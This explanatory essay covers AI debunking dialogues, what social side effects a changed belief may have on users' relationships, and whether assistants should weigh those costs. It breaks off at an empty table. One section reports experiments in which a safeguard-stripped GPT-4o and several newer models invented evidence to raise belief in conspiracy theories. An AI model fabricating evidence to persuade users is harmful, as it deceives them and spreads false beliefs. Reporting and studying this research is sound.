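# How belief change through AI conversation affects users' relationships and group belonging

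## How conversations with AI change beliefs, and why that can affect relationships

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that converse in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from a vast body of writing. People ask these assistants about health, money, politics and history, and the answers sometimes change their minds. Since 2024, psychologists have measured such changes in controlled experiments. Much of this work concerns conspiracy theories, which explain important events as the secret work of powerful people, because belief in them had a reputation for being impossible to change with evidence.

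Beliefs of this sort are often shared, meaning that a person holds them in common with people close to them or with a group they belong to. Giving up a shared belief can change how the person stands with all of them. A tie is a relationship between the user of an assistant and one other person. A social side effect is a change in the user's relationships or group belonging that follows from a change in belief or reasoning and was not the aim of the conversation. Social side effects can be gains or losses. For example, a man who drops a theory about vaccines may fall out with the friends who taught it to him and make peace with his sister, who is a nurse. Exit cost is what a person loses socially by giving up a shared belief, such as friends, standing or support. It presumably rises with social embeddedness, the extent to which people close to the believer hold the same belief.

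Researchers have often measured how conversations with AI change beliefs, but they have hardly measured the social side effects. Any account of those effects is therefore an inference that combines the AI experiments with separate research on believers, their partners and their families.

### The debunking dialogue

A debunking dialogue is a conversation in which an AI gives a person evidence against a specific false belief they hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, set the pattern that later experiments follow:

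1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing, then sets out the evidence or experiences that led them to it.
2. A language model restates the theory as a single sentence.
3. The participant rates their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true).
4. The participant and the AI exchange three rounds of messages. The AI has the participant's reasons and rating in its instructions, along with an order to persuade them that the theory is wrong.
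5. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The second half of step 1 matters most to the design because two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a general rebuttal may miss the reason that convinced a particular reader. A language model can respond to whatever the participant types. For comparison, the researchers randomly assigned other believers to chat with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better pets.

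The 2024 experiments involved 2,190 conspiracy believers and GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had the debunking dialogue than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. Costello and colleagues contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found that the effect had not faded significantly. About a third did not return for the two-month survey, but in the treated group, those who dropped out had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled AI claims as true and the other as misleading.

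Party loyalty does not seem to block the effect. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Dialogues tailored to each person's claim lowered their confidence in it, and the drop was largest among the strongest election deniers.

Nearly all these participants were paid survey-takers. The 2024 paper leaves open whether the dialogues would work on people who take part in conspiracy groups or events. This gap matters for studying social side effects because people who have built friendships around a theory have the most to lose by dropping it.

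### Which ingredient does the work

The 2024 result had several possible explanations. The facts may have persuaded people, but participants might also have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, softened their views because the AI was patient and polite, or reconsidered while writing out their reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possibilities on 2,193 people by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

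| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First study, GPT-4** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The AI had instructions to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Declared aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants took part in what they understood to be a debate | 11.9 |
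| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second study, GPT-5.2** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | One tailored message replaced the conversation | 11.8 |
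| Unrelated chat | The AI discussed another topic | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and arguments sharply weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false and was no less warm than usual, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. So friendly disagreement alone does little to change beliefs. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly attributed the change to facts and logic that answered their own claims.

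Despite the null results, conversation or a neutral manner may add something that the first study was too small to show. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the size of the effect itself. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. "Facts" also covers several things here, because the instruction to avoid evidence removed sources, precision and reasoning together.

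Among participants in the second study who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5% in the control group. The average rating after the dialogue was still 65.9, so most participants left less sure of a theory that they still thought more likely true than false. Someone whose confidence falls from 80 to 66 may have no change of position to tell their spouse about. If debunking dialogues do have social side effects, they may be easiest to find among the participants who crossed the midpoint, but nobody has checked whether those participants' social ties changed.

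Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to debunk because few facts are known yet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran debunking dialogues within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated chat. That is a smaller drop than in the work on older theories, although the samples differ. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking open questions. Those tactics may therefore account for part of the drop, but the researchers did not test them separately. Two months later, people who had discussed the Trump shooting were less inclined to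 think that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. The Kirk dialogues, however, had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a church attack in Michigan a few weeks afterwards.

### Persuasion in the other direction

The same kind of conversation can also persuade people to believe a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans across four experiments to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief could rise or fall. This also avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

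In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training. It lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour, and chance could easily explain the difference in size. The ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects. One participant rated their belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour at 49 before a conversation full of invented evidence and at 99 afterwards. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered the rating to 10.

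Corrections also worked across the sample. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it 5.8 points less after the correction than they had at the start. But participants were corrected immediately and told openly that they had been misled, whereas a user at home might never receive a correction.

The model and its instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a theory raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the original effect, while its case against worked about as well as before. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theory and often argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points even among people assigned to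 hear the case in favour.

These results qualify the finding about facts. Claims that look like facts persuade people, who can seldom check them during a conversation. The results also suggest a wider range of possible social side effects, since a conversation might separate a user from a group of fellow believers or lead the user towards such a group and away from a sceptical family.

### From a changed belief to a changed relationship

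A change of mind can reach a relationship by at least three routes. They can operate together, but they call for different evidence.

A change in belief can affect relationships by making the user disagree with people close to them. Agreement seems to help people stay close. *Shared understanding and social connection*, a review of work in psychology and neuroscience, links feeling connected to others with feeling that they see the world the same way, and notes that people tend to like others who share their attitudes. In *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025) describe how adopting a conspiracy theory could create an "attitudinal distance" between a believer and the people around them, and so make them like each other less. The same reasoning should apply to someone who gives up a theory that everyone around them still believes.

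*Belief in conspiracy theories and satisfaction in interpersonal relationships* (Toribio-Flórez, Green and Douglas, 2024) examines how conspiracy beliefs affect people's satisfaction with their close relationships. According to Toribio-Flórez's summary in HuffPost UK's *Love A Conspiracy Theory?*, people tend to be less satisfied with a relationship when they think the other person believes in conspiracy theories. When both believe, satisfaction tends to hold steady and can improve. If that is right, a debunking dialogue would strain a marriage between two believers and might ease one between a believer and a sceptic.

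A survey of real couples gives weaker support. In *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, Miculka and Imhoff (2026) surveyed both partners in two samples, of 249 and 312 couples. Partners resembled each other in their general tendency to suspect conspiracies, but there was little sign that more similar couples had happier relationships. In the first sample, a stronger tendency to suspect conspiracies was associated with a slightly worse relationship, regardless of how similar the partners were. These results count against the idea that any difference in belief harms a relationship. They do not settle what happens after a sudden change in belief, because the survey measured a stable outlook in couples who had already chosen each other and could not include couples who had separated over such a difference.

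People also have to learn of a disagreement before they can react to it. In the last of their experiments on arguing for and against conspiracies, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After a conversation in which the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to publish a post attacking it rose by 22 percentage points. These were mock posts, but they suggest that some users would tell their friends they disagree with the theory.

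In the conduct route, the user starts to treat other people differently. *Conspiracy beliefs prospectively predict health behavior and well-being during a pandemic* found that people who believed conspiracy theories in April 2020 were more likely to report by December that others had cut them off over their opinions about the coronavirus. People low in conspiracy thinking were particularly likely to end contact because of what others were saying. Someone whom an AI talks out of a theory therefore joins the group that more often ends contact. Whether they then behave like the rest of that group is unknown, although the 2024 debunking experiments did ask about intentions towards people who still believe. A change in belief can also lead the user to treat others better. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by the ADL, an American organisation that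 campaigns against antisemitism, found that AI dialogues lowered belief in such theories and made participants more favourable towards Jews.

On the substitution route, the user turns to the AI instead of to other people. A person who once took a puzzling news story to a brother or a pastor might, after a few good answers, take it to the assistant. This counts as a social side effect only if it follows from a change in the user's beliefs or reasoning, such as whose word they accept as evidence. A possible first step is greater trust in AI. Costello and colleagues found that this trust rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued against a theory, and by 0.52 after it argued in favour. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a related experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, in which participants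 trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was wrong. Greater trust in AI need not mean that people talk less with each other, and neither experiment measured whether they did.

A person whose beliefs change by any of these routes can lose ties to people who still hold the old beliefs. Bertlich and colleagues cite interviews with 15 former conspiracy believers who described feeling more isolated both when they first became involved and when they left their communities, so a person may lose one set of ties on joining and another on leaving. In two German surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, of 1,604 and 1,502 people, Bertlich and colleagues found that lonelier people were on average more inclined to believe in conspiracies, but a change in a person's beliefs did not predict a later change in their loneliness, or the reverse. Few people in these surveys had probably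 left a close-knit community of believers, so the average results could miss an effect on those who had.

### Three views of what an assistant should do

There are three main views of how an assistant should respond to a false belief that a user shares with others. The evidence-only view is that it should correct the claim as the evidence warrants and leave the social consequences to the user. The social-cost view is that what the user stands to lose should affect whether, when or how it corrects them. The coaching view is that it is better to help the user examine how they reason, mostly through questions, without arguing for a conclusion (epistemic coaching).

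## The case for correcting users on the evidence alone

The evidence-only view concerns the content of an answer, including how uncertain it is, so an assistant can still be polite. David Rand, a co-author of the debunking experiments, told The Wall Street Journal that in unpublished work an affirming AI was as effective as a neutral one at changing minds. He said a condescending AI did somewhat worse when people knew it was an AI.

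Four arguments for this view concern harm, respect for the person who asks, the effect on groups that punish dissent, and the number of people who use a single assistant. The argument from harm has a long history in philosophy. The arguments about respect and about groups that punish dissent are reconstructions, because neither the philosophers nor the debunking researchers discussed here state them outright.

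### False beliefs do harm

1. People act on their beliefs and pass them on, so false beliefs tend to harm the believer and others.
2. Someone who leaves a false belief alone to spare the believer's feelings lets that harm continue.
3. A kindness should leave people better off.
4. Therefore, sparing someone a correction is no kindness.

The classic source is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. He describes a shipowner who doubts that his old ship is safe, talks himself out of the doubt, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford finds him guilty, and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. He concludes that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He applies this rule even to minor beliefs, because talk in a village alehouse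 can keep a superstition alive, and each belief a person accepts carelessly makes them readier to accept the next.

Zamulinski (2004), in *A Defense of the Ethics of Belief*, defends Clifford's rule by elimination. He argues that people must choose between that rule, some other rule for belief, and no moral rule at all. In his view, any other rule undermines itself because people can use it effectively at most once, and having no rule produces worse results overall. An assistant that softened the truth to comfort people would have a similar problem, because users who knew it did this could no longer take comfort from its reassurances.

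Some false beliefs hurt other people. In 2020, scores of arson attacks on telecommunications equipment followed the spread of a theory that 5G masts transmitted the coronavirus (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*). There is also modest evidence for Clifford's claim that beliefs support each other. When Costello and colleagues debunked one theory in 2024, participants' average belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points, and it was still 2.5 points lower two months later. It is less clear whether corrections prevent harmful acts. Costello and colleagues report that the dialogues about Charlie Kirk's killing did not change support for political violence, although support was already low.

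Clifford's essay only partly supports the argument. His rule tells believers what they owe, but he does not say when a bystander should correct them. He does condemn anyone who would "hamper the inquiry of others", which would cover an assistant that hid evidence from a user who was looking for it, but not obviously one that stayed quiet when the user was not inquiring. Clifford also quotes Milton's remark that a man who believes a truth only because his pastor says so is a heretic in the truth. By that standard, a user who drops a theory merely because an AI called it false has replaced one unearned belief with another.

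The philosopher William James replied to Clifford that people may sometimes believe on insufficient evidence. *The Ethics of Belief* (2011), which shares its title with Clifford's essay, describes their dispute. James's reply does little to defend belief in a conspiracy theory, because he had in mind questions that evidence cannot settle, and a debunking dialogue deals with claims that the evidence counts against.

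A better objection is that losing one's friends is also a harm. A man who thinks NASA faked the moon landings may never hurt anyone by thinking so, while losing his closest friends could hurt him for years. Defenders can answer that conspiracy beliefs damage relationships too, but then they are already weighing one social harm against another. If harm is what matters, the loss of friends has to count. The argument is therefore strong for dangerous beliefs but weak for harmless ones when giving them up would mean losing close friends.

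### People who ask deserve an answer

The argument from respect does not depend on how much harm a belief does:

1. Someone who sincerely asks whether a claim is true wants to know.
2. Whether the truth is worth its social cost is a decision about that person's own life, so it belongs to them.
3. An assistant that blunts its answer to protect their friendships makes the decision for them, usually without telling them.
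4. Therefore, the assistant should give them the honest answer.

Suppose a woman asks whether a cancer remedy that her church friends recommend has been shown to work, and it has not. If the assistant guesses that the truth would isolate her and replies that opinions differ, she will not know to weigh her health against her friendships. An honest answer also leaves her free to keep the peace by saying nothing at church.

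It also seems that an AI can respect her choice and still correct her effectively, since the dialogues that Costello and colleagues tested in *Just the Facts* were not detectably less effective when the AI declared its aim.

The best objection is that someone who asks about a remedy is requesting information, and may not want three rounds of argument from an AI instructed to persuade them. Users may also ask without realising that the answer could harm their relationships or their place in a group. Whether an assistant should warn them first is part of the wider debate on paternalism, but a warning would at least leave the decision with them.

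Many users mention a false belief without asking about it. For example, a man might ask for help with a birthday speech for his brother and say they both know the government brought down the Twin Towers. The assistant doesn't deceive him by writing the speech, and it probably doesn't take a decision away from him either. Under the argument from respect, the assistant must not mislead him if he goes on to ask about the towers, but it has little reason to raise the subject itself. The case for raising it has to rest on one of the other arguments.

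### Proposals to correct people who have not asked

This limit matters because several proposals for using debunking AI would reach people who have not asked for it. Costello and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that search engines could answer conspiracy-related searches with AI summaries that invite a response. They also suggest that AI accounts could reply to people who post conspiracy claims, to benefit the poster and anyone watching. Walsh, in *MIT study*, reports Rand's idea of inviting believers on forums such as Reddit to debate the AI.

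Some of this already exists. Rand told The Wall Street Journal that his team runs Bluesky accounts that check a post when someone tags them, and that it plans versions for X and Facebook. He also advises people who know a believer to open the team's free DebunkBot website and have the believer talk to it on the spot.

| Use of debunking AI | Has the believer asked for a correction? | Who can see it? |
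|---|---|---|
| DebunkBot website | Yes, unless someone else pressed them to try it | The believer and anyone with them |
| Invitation on a forum | They choose to accept a debate | The believer |
| Summary above search results | They searched for the topic, perhaps hoping for support | The believer |
| Account that checks tagged posts | Usually not, since anyone can tag the post | Anyone who reads the replies |
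| Account that replies to conspiracy posts | No | Anyone who reads the replies |

Even when someone does ask, that person may not be the one who holds the belief. On X, users can summon the AI assistant Grok by tagging it in a public conversation. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 79.8% of 169,137 such requests were replies in existing threads, which suggests that people often ask about someone else's post. Users may also have motives other than curiosity. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 47,899 requests for Grok to check a post. An AI classifier judged that 24.4% were rhetorical or contained no question, and spot checks found users who had tagged Grok to mock the poster.

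In these cases, answering the asker also publicly corrects the poster. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach only small audiences, but those audiences can still include the poster's friends. Respecting the asker's question doesn't determine how the assistant should treat the poster.

The proposals also face practical objections. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, predicted in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) that debunking chatbots would become the subject of new theories and scare believers away. AI search summaries may also be a poor way to deliver corrections. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

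The debunking papers discuss several risks, but not social harm to the believer. The 2024 paper lists limitations such as its sample and choice of model, and the main deployment risk it discusses is misuse. It proposes anonymous conversations as a way to attract believers. Anonymity might also hide the conversation from a believer's friends, though the paper does not give that reason. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues treat a believer's social network as a possible obstacle to correction, but do not consider what the believer might lose in that network.

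The researchers set out to learn whether beliefs change and why. They do not argue in these papers that an assistant should ignore social consequences, so their silence on the subject does not make them supporters of the evidence-only view.

### Groups that punish dissent

Exit costs are not accidents of nature. Groups create some of them, by shunning members who change their minds, and this gives the evidence-only view an argument against any policy of softening corrections:

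1. Exit costs tend to be highest in the groups that punish dissent most harshly.
2. If assistants soften corrections as exit costs rise, members of those groups get the weakest corrections.
3. Those members are often the ones who hear the least contrary evidence from other people.
4. Therefore, a policy of softening gives the harshest groups the most protection from correction, and leaves the members who most need evidence with the least.

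Two parents might ask an assistant the same question about a vaccine. If the assistant gives a clear answer to the parent whose friends wouldn't mind a change of view, but a vague one to the parent whose community expels people who vaccinate, that community has in effect influenced what the assistant tells a member in private. Clifford's essay offers some support for this argument, because when he considers people raised with "a horror of doubt", he shifts the blame towards whoever taught them to fear it.

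Evidence can weaken a belief in at least some people whose friends share it. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, participants rated how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who scored highest on this measure of social embeddedness, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, compared with about 13 points in the whole sample. Costello and colleagues found no reliable link between embeddedness and the size of the effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a considerably weaker effect among the most embedded believers. They also measured agreement but not whether people would be punished for changing their minds, and a family can share a theory without minding much when someone drops it.

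The obvious reply is that the member, rather than the group, bears the consequences of the correction. A mother who learns the truth about vaccines may lose her home and her childcare, while the community carries on as before. It is hard to ask her to bear that loss to deny the community a privilege. There is also no evidence that groups would punish dissent more harshly if assistants became more tactful.

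The second premise can also be challenged. Someone who thinks the assistant should consider the social consequences of changing a user's beliefs could have it give both parents the same facts and offer the second more help with any consequences that might follow. The argument is persuasive against withholding the answer or making it vague, but it does not rule out extra care in how the assistant delivers it.

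### Small omissions add up

1. A widely used assistant answers the same questions for a very large number of people.
2. A rule for softening answers applies to all of them, so its omissions point in the same direction and do not cancel out.
3. A society needs some agreement on facts to settle its disputes, such as who won an election.
4. Therefore, omissions that seem harmless one at a time can together weaken what a society is able to agree on.

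Clifford worried about what one villager might say in an alehouse, and an AI assistant has a much larger audience. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language fact-checking requests on X to two AI assistants, Grok and Perplexity. Wack and Warren put the total at 1,555,275 between February and September 2025. If the assistants had softened one answer in a hundred, they would have given about 15,500 softened answers on one platform in eight months.

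Debunking researchers also cite scale, but as a reason to use the technology rather than an argument against tact. Costello and colleagues suggest that dialogues soon after a crisis could improve "collective epistemics", or how well people form beliefs together. According to the ADL report, chatbots may help reduce antisemitism at scale.

Omissions can also leave people doubting things that are true. Wack and Warren found that when users asked Grok to check posts and it gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of them to be true. An assistant that followed the evidence would therefore often confirm claims that users had doubted. That could also have social effects, for instance if a user had accused a relative of spreading lies.

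Scale also multiplies errors, which is a problem for the argument. A mistaken assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, far more people than a mistaken friend would mislead. Costello and colleagues showed that AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them, and Rand himself warned in The Wall Street Journal that a commercial model might have instructions not to be entirely accurate. Models also often make mistakes without such instructions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots about claims it was checking and found multiple errors. It advises particular caution with breaking news.

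Defenders can reply that the remedy for errors is greater accuracy, and that tact does not make a wrong answer right. This reply works well for settled questions, such as whether 5G spreads viruses, but less well for the disputed posts that people often bring to Grok. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. On such questions, the evidence-only view itself requires an assistant to say that the answer is uncertain, and a user has much less reason to break with friends over the answer.

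## The case for weighing the social costs of a correction

The argument starts from the idea that a false belief can be useful to the person who holds it. If a belief helps a man keep his friends, an assistant that talks him out of it also takes away that benefit. He ends up better off only if he gains more from being right than he loses in his friendships.

### Why people might hold beliefs for social reasons

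Accurate beliefs are usually useful, and many false beliefs are just mistakes. But people become attached to some false beliefs, search for reasons to keep them and judge the evidence unfairly. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), an article for Cardiff University, the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that error alone cannot explain this behavior and that the cause is often social. People depend on the impression they make, others judge them by their beliefs, and the beliefs that make the best impression are not always the best supported.

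Williams describes two kinds of socially adaptive belief, meaning belief that a person holds partly because of its effect on other people. Some are beliefs that a person benefits from spreading, such as a flattering view of themselves or a low opinion of a rival group. Others show which group the person is loyal to. Communities encourage both kinds when they reward members who find arguments for the group's views and shun members who challenge them. In *Socially adaptive belief*, Williams adds that people can form these beliefs through unconscious expectations of how others will react. The beliefs are therefore still sincere, unlike those of someone who only pretends to agree with their friends.

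Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, gives a similar account of political disputes over facts. Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to whether it fits the beliefs of one's group. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (2013), Kahan argues that this tendency often serves a person's interests. An ordinary American's mistake about climate change does not alter the climate, because nothing she does as a voter or consumer is large enough to matter. But if her friends treat the question as a test of loyalty, disagreeing with them could make them think her stupid or untrustworthy. Kahan calls the benefit of holding beliefs that express group loyalty "expressive utility". In *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions* (2017), he accepts that identity-protective cognition produces inaccurate beliefs, but denies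 that this makes it irrational.

She could also keep her friends by changing her mind and saying nothing. Kahan suggests, though, that people convey a belief most credibly when they actually hold it (*Is politically motivated reasoning rational?*, a draft on the Cultural Cognition Project's website).

If siding with their group serves people's interests, as Kahan argues, careful thinkers should do it more than others, because they are better at finding flaws in unwelcome evidence. They would do it less if careless thinking were the cause. Kahan tested this on 1,750 American adults, who answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The best scorers were the most likely to reason in line with their politics. This fits his account, but it does not show that friendship was the motive, since careful thinkers may also know more arguments for their own side.

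Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo's *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy* (2025) gives four reasons why people keep a view when they know that millions reject it. They may think that those who disagree are ignorant or biased, regard the question as subjective or unknowable, expect bad social or personal consequences from changing their minds, or fail to put in the mental effort. In a study of 1,250 Americans, Oktar and Lombrozo measured the first three reasons and found that together they helped predict who would keep their view. Oktar calls a belief functional when it ties a person to a family, religion or other group. A false belief may have this function, but an assistant cannot assume that it does, because people also keep beliefs for other reasons.

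### Comparing the gain from being right with the exit cost

Suppose that Tom and all his friends believe that global warming is natural. Two quantities determine whether he would be better off changing his mind:

- **Expected gain from being right** = the chance that the false belief leads to harm × the size of that harm
- **Expected exit cost** = the chance that his friends find out and reject him × what he would lose if they did

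A user is better off changing their mind if they gain more than they lose by it. The chance that a correction persuades them does not affect this comparison, because they neither gain nor lose if they are not persuaded.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing his friends would be 100 points of harm and that there is a 30% chance they would reject him. His expected harm from giving up the false belief is then 30 points. Suppose also that his opinion has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether the country adopts a climate policy worth 10 points to him. His expected gain from being right is a millionth of a point, so on this comparison he should keep the false belief.

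Now suppose that Tom has a treatable cancer, and he and his friends believe that a herbal remedy will cure it. Suppose also that this belief gives him a 1 in 5 chance of skipping treatment and dying, and that his death counts as 1,000 points of harm. His expected gain from being right is 200 points, while his expected social loss is still 30. Even if he were certain to lose all his friends, a loss of 100 points, he would be better off knowing the truth.

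| False belief | Whose interests count | Expected gain from being right | Expected exit cost | Better to change his mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is natural | Tom's | 0.000001 | 30 | No |
| The remedy cures cancer | Tom's | 200 | 30 | Yes |
| Warming is natural | Tom's and those of 300 million other people | 300 | 30 | Yes |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on whose interests count. If the climate policy is worth 10 points to each of 300 million people, a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding its outcome is worth 300 points, ten times Tom's exit cost. Kahan would probably reject this calculation, since he treats an ordinary person's influence as too small to matter. But an assistant that applies the same rule to millions of users cannot assume that its own influence is too small.

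In the draft, Kahan describes a "tragedy of the science communications commons", in which each person does well by believing what their group believes, but the public as a whole is slow to recognise the dangers it faces. His argument that a false belief can be good for one person therefore does not extend to society.

The comparison also leaves out some possible benefits of correcting Tom. He may care about the truth for its own sake, or he may have a daughter who would be relieved that he had changed his mind. An assistant will seldom know any of these quantities, including whether the user is at risk. If Tom asks about the remedy without saying that he is ill, the assistant has to allow that he might be. On these numbers, a 15% chance of illness would raise the expected gain to 30 points, equal to the exit cost. An assistant that is unsure should therefore lean towards correcting medical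 beliefs.

### Why persuasive facts do not settle the dispute

If people hold conspiracy theories for social reasons, evidence might do little to change their minds. Oktar told Nautilus, for *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025), that nobody should expect information alone to have "a large and robust effect" on a belief that serves a function. In the same article, Thomas Costello conceded that talking with ChatGPT will not always persuade true believers, but said that believers can revise their views when the evidence is compelling enough.

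In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues cite Williams among those who see conspiracy beliefs as socially adaptive or as signals to a group. The paper's experiments count against the idea that such motives make believers immune to evidence. Debunking dialogues lowered belief among people whose friends and family largely shared it, and among people who called their theory very or extremely important to how they understood the world. Belief in the second group fell 9.8 points more than after an unrelated chat, compared with 14.7 points for everyone who rated their theory as less important, and the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

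Another result seems to conflict with Kahan's prediction about careful thinkers. Using data from the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the dialogues had a larger effect on people who said they were willing to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Kahan measured performance on puzzles and Costello and colleagues measured an attitude. Participants also described their attitude about 12 days after the dialogue, so being persuaded may have affected their answers.

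The experiments provide less evidence about the milder claim that social motives are one of several reasons for a belief. Participants gave their ratings in private, where no friend could reward or punish them, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the setting isolates people from their social networks. A socially adaptive belief might weaken in those conditions and recover when the person is back among friends. The 2024 effect had not faded significantly after two months, which counts against this possibility. However, participants may not have told anyone that they had changed their minds, in which case their friends would have had no reason to punish them.

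Costello and colleagues may be right that facts can overcome social motives, but that wouldn't refute the social-cost view, which is about what happens to people after they change their minds. On Kahan's account, resisting evidence protects a person's relationships. A man who can resist his brother-in-law's arguments may be unable to resist an AI that has a detailed answer to each of his reasons. He could then give up the belief in a few minutes, before he has thought about how holding it helped protect his relationships.

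The social-cost view is more relevant if debunking works, because an assistant that cannot change a user's mind is unlikely to damage their friendships by trying. If it can, it has a reason to consider how the change might affect those friendships. But the experiments do not show that anyone lost a friend, and some participants may have been easy to persuade precisely because nobody close to them cared what they believed.

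### Whether people already count the cost

Defenders of the evidence-only view can reply that adults know their own friends and families. A woman who asks an assistant whether vaccines cause autism probably has some idea of how her family would take the answer. If she changes her mind anyway, she may have decided that the truth is worth the friction with them.

*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025), a theoretical paper, offers this reply some support. It describes the expected loss of status, trust or membership as a strong deterrent to changing one's mind. If that is right, people who change their minds may mostly be those who don't expect much trouble or are willing to accept it.

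The reply is weaker if the expectation is unconscious, as Williams thinks it can be. An unconscious fear of rejection might make the woman resist evidence. If good evidence overcomes that resistance, she may still not have thought about being rejected, and she can't have consented to it unless she has.

Some evidence suggests that people rarely mention such costs. In a study reported in the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper, Oktar and Lombrozo reminded people that much of the American public disagreed with them on a subject such as vaccines or the afterlife, then asked whether this made them question their own view, and why. Of the 294 people who had an opinion, 94.2% said it did not. Only 2.5% of these people's explanations mentioned the consequences of changing their minds, while 29.2% appealed to matters such as better evidence or competence. Their example of a consequence is fear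 of death, which is not a social cost.

These figures may mean that people are unaware of the social costs, or that the costs are too small to mention. Oktar and Lombrozo expect the 2.5% to be an underestimate, because people cannot always report why they believe things, and more than a third of the explanations were too unclear to classify. The question was also about disagreement with the general public, and people might think much more about the consequences of contradicting their own family.

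In a second study, Oktar and Lombrozo asked directly about social costs. Participants who had kept their view rated several possible reasons, including that "changing my view could damage my relationships with important people in my life". This kind of reason also covered threats to their sense of who they are. Participants gave it slightly less weight on religious questions than on average, which is unexpected if shared faith is a typical example of a belief with a social function, though few of them may have belonged to communities that punish doubt.

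People can also misjudge the costs. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* notes that perceptions of social cost can change. A user may fear a rejection that wouldn't happen or fail to foresee one that would. A conversation about how friends are likely to react could help the user judge the risk more accurately.

A better defense of the evidence-only view is that people can usually weigh the social consequences after they change their minds, because friends can react only once they find out. A woman who privately stops believing that vaccines are dangerous can wait a month before deciding whether to tell her sister. But she can't simply decide to believe it again, so she has to either tell her sister or hide her doubts, which may be a strain in a close relationship. For users who would have wanted to think about this beforehand, a warning is more useful before the correction than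 after it.

### Strong and weak versions of the view

On the strong version of the social-cost view, an assistant should sometimes leave a false belief uncorrected because giving it up would do too much harm to the user's relationships or group belonging. On the weak version, an assistant should always answer truthfully, but consider social costs in deciding when to raise a subject, how to explain the evidence and what help to offer afterwards.

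| Situation | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
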